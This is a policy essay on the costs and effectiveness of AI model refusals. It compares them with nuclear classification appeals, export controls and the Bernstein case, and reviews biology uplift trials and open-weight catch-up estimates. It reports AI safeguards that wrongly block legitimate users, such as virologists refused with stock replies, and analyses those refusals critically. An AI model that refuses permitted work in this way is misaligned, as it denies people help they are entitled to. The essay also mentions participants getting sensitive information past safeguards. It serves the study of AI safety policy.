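Whichever response a developer chooses, its safeguards will sometimes block legitimate users, such as a virologist with every permit who asks a routine question and gets a stock reply. Officials who guard nuclear secrets and license exports make similar mistakes, and the law gives the people affected some ways to object. Outsiders have the weakest rights and usually can't see what they are objecting to.

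### Objecting to a nuclear classification

Under Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone with access to Restricted Data who thinks officials have classified something wrongly is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. The person's agency must give a first response within 60 days and may not retaliate. A challenger who is dissatisfied with the answer, or has received none after 180 days, can appeal to the Energy Department's Director of Classification, and then to the department's Director for Environment, Health, Safety and Security, whose decision is final.

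The agency may decide only whether a reviewer applied the classification guide correctly. It must send any complaint that the guide itself is wrong to the Director of Classification. AI developers need to divide complaints the same way. An engineer can retrain a safety classifier that misclassifies a harmless question, but if the classifier correctly applied a bad rule, somebody with authority over the policy has to change the rule.

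People without access can propose that the department declassify something. The proposal must describe the information, which is difficult for someone who isn't allowed to see it, and the regulation sets no deadline for an answer. Anyone can also request a review of a particular document if they identify it well enough for staff to find. Officials then review it line by line. They can decline a request if they reviewed the same information in the past two years, and they don't accept requests for documents that contain only nuclear weapon designs.

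A requester who is refused has 60 days to appeal. For ordinary national security secrets, the department has 60 working days to decide, and the requester can then appeal to an interagency panel outside the department. For Restricted Data, the regulation sets no deadline for the decision. It also allows no appeal to the panel, because the panel's authority comes from a presidential order and Restricted Data falls under a statute. Restricted Data therefore has the weakest outside check, even though it is the most broadly defined category.

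Some of the smaller rules are better. An official who hears an appeal must consider whether the information should now be declassified, even if the refusal was correct under the current guide. If it should, the official proposes declassifying it and tells the requester. The department also posts its responses online, with anything still secret removed, so that the next person can build on them. Staff who negligently misclassify information face penalties, which in principle cover excessive secrecy as well as leaks. This matters because employees who are blamed only for leaks will learn to withhold more.

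### Objecting to an export decision

An exporter unsure whether an item is on the control list can ask BIS to classify it, and its regulations allow 14 days for an answer. An exporter whose licence application fails can appeal within the Commerce Department. Getting into court is much harder. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) observed that almost the only way to get there was to claim that the government had violated a constitutional right. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 still exempts most export decisions from the general statute under which people sue federal agencies.

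The table gives the export deadlines as an appeals court described them in 1999. BIS still has the 90-day limit.

| Procedure | Who may use it | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a nuclear classification | People with access to the information | Their agency, then two Energy Department officials in turn | First response in 60 days |
| Proposal to declassify | Anyone | Energy Department | None |
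| Review of a particular nuclear document | Anyone who can identify it | Energy Department, with one internal appeal | None for deciding the appeal |
| Export licence (1999) | The exporter | Commerce Department, or the President on referral | 90 days, but none after referral |
| Appeal against a refused licence (1999) | The exporter | Commerce Department | "A reasonable time" |

### What a blocked user can do

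Trusted access lets some people apply in advance for an exception, as they would for a licence, so nobody has to reconsider the refusal that prompted the application.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also taken appeals from people whose accounts they closed. A ban is a dated decision about a particular person, which gives a reviewer much more to examine than a refused question does. In the RefusalBench tests, nearly all of the Claude models' refusals mentioned only safety policy in general, so the user could not have known which rule to dispute. A publisher who got such a refusal while checking a toxicology textbook could do little except rephrase the question or try a competitor's model.

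Outside reviewers mostly check whether models answer dangerous requests, rather than whether they refuse harmless ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, tested whether Fable 5's safeguards could stop dangerous requests. RefusalBench did measure refusals of harmless requests, but developers are free to ignore its results. No outside body can order either company to answer a question.

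### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, got further than most people who have challenged an export control on information. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, and later wrote instructions in English that translated the code almost word for word. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it treated Snuffle as a munition and told him he would need a licence to export the paper, the code or the instructions. A long exchange of letters did not clarify the rules, and he sued in February 1995.

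Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton had moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged that department's rules too. According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ruled for him again in August 1997 but put her order on hold while the government appealed.

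A panel of three appeals judges upheld her decision by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. The majority opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. It then applied three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship:

- The restraint may last only for a short, specified time.
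- A court must be able to review it quickly.
- The censor must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified.

The Commerce Department's rules failed all three requirements. They set a 90-day limit on decisions, but officials could refer an application to the President and then wait indefinitely. Internal appeals had no firm deadline, and applicants could not go to court. Officials could also refuse any licence that seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, a standard the judges thought hardly limited them. The judges also noted evidence that people in the field were already censoring themselves to avoid annoying the licensing office.

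The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that it can have a function and still receive constitutional protection. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought most people who export encryption code want it to work and have no interest in reading it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, without striking them down for everyone.

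For AI models, the disagreement matters most in cybersecurity. A model's written explanation of a software flaw is meant for people to read, so it has a strong claim to protection under the majority's reasoning. A working program that exploits the flaw looks more like the tool that worried Nelson.

The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, or decide how strictly courts should examine such rules in general. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened the encryption rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court dismissed the appeal and returned the case to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in July 2003 Patel ruled that he lacked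 standing, the legal right to bring the case.

Summaries often give the withdrawn opinion more weight than it has. A ruling from the same period, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), still stands. In that case, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the amended rules (text on Justia), so the ruling did not settle whether a licensing scheme for code needs the *Freedman* safeguards.

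Bernstein's lawsuit may well have helped to loosen the rules, but it left no binding decision for the next person to rely on. The government's retreats over the *Progressive* article and the June 2026 order also left no binding decision. A developer can make the same mistake by unblocking one persistent complainant without changing the classifier.

### If refusals become law

If Congress required a licence to release a powerful model and made refusing certain subjects a condition of getting one, the state would be deciding what the model may tell people. The developer could challenge that decision in court, and users might be able to as well.

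In *Governing AI R&D*, Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute support restricting the release of dangerous models and want the restrictions to survive in court. They doubt that judges would treat a model as a speaker with rights, but they expect courts to protect people who use a model to express themselves, partly because the First Amendment also protects listeners.

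Mark and Scher classify a licensing scheme as an administrative prior restraint. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each denial. If judges decided that the scheme regulated speech based on its subject, it would also have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think filtering out help with biological weapons could well count as this kind of regulation and still meet that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was planning an imminent attack.

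*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* helps the government less than has been suggested. The ban in that case covered help given to named groups, but a refusal rule built into a public model applies to everybody, including students. The case better supports something like a catch-all control, which depends on knowing who the recipient is.

Classifying AI research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, subject to the strict test that Judge Warren applied in the *Progressive* case. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power the way the bomb's had been. Evidence of AI's capabilities has grown since then, but a model outperforming experts on biology tasks does not prove that publishing a particular research paper would cause a disaster.

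Mark and Scher make three errors about *Bernstein*. They describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws, but it was an encryption method. They write that the government withdrew the case, but the court dismissed the appeal after the rules changed. Most important, they write that the appeals court denied protection to object code, but the Ninth Circuit ruled only on source code. They use the supposed ruling to argue that model weights are unprotected, since weights, like object code, instruct a machine and not a reader. That may turn out to be right, but *Bernstein* does not establish it.

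A licensing law would also give developers rights when the government tried to revoke a licence. Mark and Scher expect courts to require notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, usually before the licence is revoked. In an emergency the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as it does when it seizes diseased food. An order like the one of June 2026, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no written details, would need that exception.

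They find that no existing agency has the authority for either scheme, so Congress would have to act. The usual rulemaking process is also slow. White House review of a significant rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second review 90 more. Approval to collect information from companies is a separate process, which they estimate takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 with the final 60-day review.

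One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI licensing from White House review and public comment. This would speed up rulemaking by removing much of the public's chance to object. The exemption is easier to accept if anyone affected by a particular decision still gets reasons, a deadline and review by a judge.

### What the state transparency laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state.

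In California, a developer that kept all virology questions away from its best model would probably have to disclose that restriction. It would not have to explain why it blocked a particular virologist, or answer the virologist's message. A wrongly refused question doesn't count as a safety incident either. Zhang and Henderson's point that federal law can override state law suggests that even these duties could be weaker for nuclear information.

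### Private speed and public duties

The main argument for leaving refusals to companies is speed. Anthropic relaxed its biology rules for everyone within two months of releasing Fable 5, about as long as a federal agency has to send its first reply to a classification challenge. A company can also refuse a plainly dangerous request without first proving its case to a judge. But Anthropic was free to leave those rules in place. A public agency owes people reasons and a way to appeal, although the Restricted Data rules show how little those duties can require.

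A restriction can also combine the two kinds of rule without giving users the advantages of either. If Anthropic's post-suspension classifier wrongly blocks a programmer, the First Amendment offers no obvious help because the classifier enforces a company rule, even though government pressure produced that rule.

Companies are better placed than legislators to decide which questions to refuse, since the right answer changes with each model. A law could instead require companies to publish their rules, give a reason for each block and review it by a fixed date. Developers could adopt a small version of the *Freedman* safeguards without waiting for a law. A blocked user could ask for a review, a specialist outside the team that built the classifier would answer within two weeks, and the block would lapse if the company couldn't justify it.

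The workload looks manageable. In the earlier illustrative case, a classifier wrongly flagged about 100,000 of 10 million conversations. If users asked for a review of one in a hundred of those flagged conversations, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take one specialist about 167 hours, or roughly a month of work.

Someone with bad intentions could also file requests to learn exactly where the line is. The nuclear rules suggest how to limit that. Trusted-access users, like people with access to Restricted Data, would get a detailed ruling and could dispute the rule itself. Everyone else would learn which published category their request was blocked under and whether the company had changed its decision. If a reviewer found that the classifier had applied the rule correctly but the rule was too broad, the company would tell the user and reopen the rule, as the Energy Department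 must when an appeal turns up information that no longer needs to be secret.

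## Measuring whether withholding knowledge works

An appeals process can correct wrongly applied blocks, but it can't reveal that a correctly applied rule protects nobody because anyone with bad intentions can get the same answer elsewhere. To find that out, a developer has to compare what people achieve with and without the answer. Governments have seldom made that comparison for their own controls, but the evidence they left suggests that secrecy about methods is better at delaying a capable opponent than at stopping one.

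### What each regime's record shows

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). Six countries had tested a nuclear device by the end of that decade. Secrecy about weapon design may have helped limit the spread, but so did alliances, inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the cost of making plutonium. We can't tell from the number of nuclear states how much each of these contributed.

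The Australia Group's record has the same weakness. Western firms supplied Iraq and Libya in the 1980s, and tighter controls made such purchases harder. But the two countries bought mostly chemicals and equipment, so their cases help little in judging what the later controls on technology added. BIS's annual figures on licences, processing days and buyer checks measure the office's workload rather than the effect of its controls.

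The evidence is clearer where a government held back one particular thing, because the dates are known.

| Control | What it held back | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Progressive* restraining order and injunction, 1979 | One magazine article | A little over six months | A newspaper printed the secret |
| Dutch export licence, 2012 | One bird flu paper | Three days from application to licence, after months of dispute | The ministry approved publication |
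| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 19 days | The department withdrew it |

These are short delays. A delay is worth having if somebody uses the time, for example to repair software or guard a stock of plutonium, but otherwise it only postpones the same weapon.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how well secrecy protected its work by asking young physicists with recent doctorates to design a bomb from public sources alone. The Nth Country Experiment was named for the worry at the time about which country would be next to build a nuclear weapon.

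David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for another job at the laboratory in 1966. They could read anything unclassified but had to avoid classified material, and they could have the laboratory's computers run calculations for them. They had security clearances only because whatever they designed would be Restricted Data from the moment they wrote it down.

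A small committee supervised them, and the two sides could communicate only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, said this was to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The managers evidently thought that an expert's reaction to a half-formed idea could reveal as much as a document.

Livermore expected the project to last a year. The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967. The physicists briefed government agencies, and Frank told Dobson only after the last briefing that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its power would have been on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

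Three person-years is very little work to uncover a secret that the government had guarded since 1946, and even that may be an overestimate. The physicists chose the harder of the two approaches used in 1945, partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers at the time remarked that a real country might care more about quick results.

However, Frank thought that an arbitrary trio of physicists would probably have failed, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s had not. They built nothing, and their report estimated that the plants to make the plutonium would cost $60 million, employ several hundred people and take about $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still regards access to nuclear material as the most significant barrier. At least for a country with good scientists,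 then, secrecy about design added little to the much larger obstacle of getting the material.

The Energy Department still withholds the experiment's bibliography, although every item in it was unclassified. This is a sensible use of the compilation rule, because the list would save a reader much of the work of finding the sources.

### Phillips and the aftermath of the H-bomb article

John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, repeated part of this experiment on his own in 1976 to embarrass the government into guarding plutonium better. He described himself as a below-average physics student, and Zhang and Henderson quote him as saying, "If I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could." This is weaker evidence than Livermore's, because he was judging his own example, whereas weapons designers followed the Livermore work for three years. He made a sounder point about policy,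 that if students can produce plausible designs, it makes sense to spend the effort on guarding the material.

Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a court order fails to keep information secret. Its accuracy had alarmed Judge Warren, yet *The Progressive* printed corrections a month after publishing it. The next countries to announce hydrogen bomb tests were India in 1998 and North Korea in 2016, and many outside experts doubted both claims. No public evidence links either country's programme to the article.

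That is reassuring, but a scientist in a government laboratory whom the article had saved from a dead end would have had no reason to say so. The Livermore physicists give a better reason to think the article did little harm. They believed their own fission design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. If they were right, a country with Morland's article would still have needed a fission bomb, a test site and a large industry to make use of it.

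### Why written facts may not be the bottleneck

The experiment led Frank to think that stolen blueprints might give away some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on. Many people after the war had believed instead that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper.

Sociologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and working beside someone who already has it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic case in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons design. They argued that designers rely on judgement formed in a community where senior colleagues review each proposal. Later nuclear states had to redo much of the work, even with help from spies. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the skill stopped passing from one generation to the next, nuclear weapons could in a sense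 be uninvented.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers the Soviet and American programmes and smaller ones such as those of Iraq and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She found that results depended heavily on stable teams and good management. Secrecy hindered the work because scientists who weren't allowed to talk to each other couldn't pass on what they knew.

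If the tacit-knowledge argument is right, a refusal policy that keeps written facts from people protects against very little. But a model can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment, ask what the user did and suggest a change, which is much of what a senior colleague does. The Livermore managers banned that kind of exchange because they thought it would spoil their test. So the argument was strong against censoring books, but whether it also holds for models depends on how well they coach, which researchers have begun to measure.

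### The trial with 153 novices

The largest test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence.

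The participants received only safety training and, before the random assignment, four hours of training on how to use a language model. Each task had a stated goal, and the participants had to find the method themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
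| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row is well within chance. The difference in the second could also be chance, but only just (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks statistically and estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

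Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the headline result is easy to overread. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial gives reasonable evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on untrained people, but almost none against a moderate effect.

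The details complicate the tacit-knowledge argument. Growing cells depends on manual skill and a practised eye, so the researchers had expected novices to struggle, but more than half of those without a model succeeded. Assembling DNA depends more on analysis, yet the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful source, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

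METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published reflections by one of the trial's organisers. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and it was one of the models the novices used a few months later. A developer that relied on that score alone would have greatly overestimated how much o3 helped beginners in the lab.

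### Computer tasks and expert teams

The effect is much larger for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. Experts using only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards of the time gave little protection.

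Developers' own tests, like Zhang's, mostly grade plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) described an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The institute found no such trial by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

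When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a tool that acts on a user's behalf, that July, it turned on its biological safeguards as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive proof that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quoted a more confident statement, that it was "definitely not true" that models still offer only what a search would find. Both positions are defensible, since a model can offer more than a search engine without getting a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

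The models have improved a good deal since. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete one. The average for the older Opus 4.5 was 5.6, better than its successor's, so the measure is noisy.

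By June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors are trained teams with money, very different from the undergraduates in the Cambridge laboratory.

In Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a document of test results published in September, experts rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists put the model level with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. When three reviewers in one field disagree that much, a single average is of little use to a policymaker.

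The same card describes a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each working with someone skilled at using models, planned how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists'. Across the tests, reviewers also found that users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. This may be why a model that barely helps novices in the lab still helps experts.

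The most useful recent figure comes from Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams using the model had 16 hours to complete a research task. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the model saved about 13. However, no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved time on plans that would probably have failed.

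### How long a refusal delays someone

Export officials say a product has "foreign availability" if buyers can get something comparable from a country that doesn't control it. Controlling such a product at home mainly reduces domestic firms' sales. An AI refusal likewise offers protection only while no other source gives an equally good answer.

For AI models, the most important other source is open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

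Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If those gaps hold, an open-weight model will match its general ability in about February 2027 and its cybersecurity ability in May or June. Many of the questions Fable 5.2 refuses are ones Fable 5 could already have answered in June, and by the general estimate, an open-weight model reached Fable 5's level in September.

When a model refuses someone, they can wait for another model or do the work without one. The refusal delays them by whichever takes less time. Suppose an open-weight model will match the answer *g* months after the refusing model's release, the person needs the answer *s* months after that release, and working without it would take *w* extra months. The delay is then the smaller of *g* − *s* and *w*, or zero if the open-weight model can give the answer before they need it.

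| Who asks | *g* | *s* | *w* | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in biology, ready on release day | 3 | 0 | No realistic alternative | 3 months |
| Novice who spends four months setting up a laboratory | 3 | 4 | No realistic alternative | None |
| Expert team with a task like those in the Mythos 5.2 tests | 3 | 0 | 13 working days | Under 3 weeks |
| Attacker who needs an unpatched software flaw | 6 to 7 | 0 | Depends on skill | Up to 6 or 7 months |

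The cybersecurity row gives the strongest support for strict refusals. A six-month delay is long enough to repair many flaws, especially if the developer gives vetted defenders the unrestricted model in the meantime. In biology, a three-month delay is short compared with the time needed to stockpile medicines, and the weaknesses a pathogen exploits are not patched the way software flaws are. The expert row is the least encouraging, because teams that can already do the work lose only the time the model would have saved them. But a long project has many tasks the model could speed up, and the lost weeks would add up if each task held up the next.

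Both gaps are rough guides. The three-month figure comes from general benchmarks, and a model can do well on those and badly on virology, particularly if its developer filtered the training data. A closed rival might also answer the question today, which would make *g* zero; a few models in RefusalBench refused almost nothing. An open-weight model that scores somewhat lower on benchmarks may already be more useful to a hostile person than a better one that refuses half their questions.

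Open-weight models also never finish catching up while closed models keep improving. They will match any particular answer within months, but as long as the gap lasts, people who depend on them will have help that is some months old, and defenders who have the newest model will have an advantage.

### What a developer should measure

Developers should first measure uplift against a realistic baseline. The control groups in the Hong and Zhang studies had the internet but no language model, whereas in December 2026 anyone can also download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer should therefore compare three groups, one with public sources including the best open-weight model, one with the developer's own model as released to the public, and one with the same model without safeguards. The difference between the first and third groups is the uplift that safeguards need to prevent, and the difference between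 the second and third is how much they do prevent.

Such trials need to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, as in the Cambridge trial, a developer would need roughly 250 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That total of about 500 is more than three times the number Hong and colleagues recruited. Counting intermediate steps and days saved costs less, because these measures reveal a difference long before enough people finish.

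The developer should also decide in advance what result would change its policy. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed its higher biology threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers a rough scale. Its forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The same kind of panel had expected 27% of novices with models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did, so its estimate of the danger should also be discounted somewhat.

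The developer should then track when other models can answer the questions it blocks. Each month, it can put a fixed set of these questions for each subject to the leading open-weight models and its rivals' public models. Specialists should grade the answers, because a benchmark score won't show whether a particular answer is any good. Anthropic did a small version of this in June, when it ran weaker models on the tasks behind the government's order.

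A match should trigger a review of the block, not lift it automatically. If every company dropped a rule as soon as one competitor did, the most careless developer would set the standard for all. A block can also discourage someone acting on impulse, who may not bother to install another model. These studies did not measure that effect, so a developer that relies on it should test it.

The same calculation should include harm to legitimate users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average doesn't show who is blocked, since a virologist may be blocked several times a day and a translator never. A developer should report the rate for each profession, using data from its trusted-access applicants and from volunteers who agree to say what work they do.

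Days are a good common unit for all three measurements. If an unrestricted model saves an expert team 13 working days on a task, a refusal delays a hostile team by 13 days and does the same to every honest team that asks for similar help. If one blocked request in a thousand comes from a hostile team, honest researchers lose 999 × 13, or nearly 13,000, working days for each 13-day delay to an attacker. A developer might still accept that loss to hold back an epidemic, but it should know the figure, and it can reduce it sharply by approving honest teams for trusted access.
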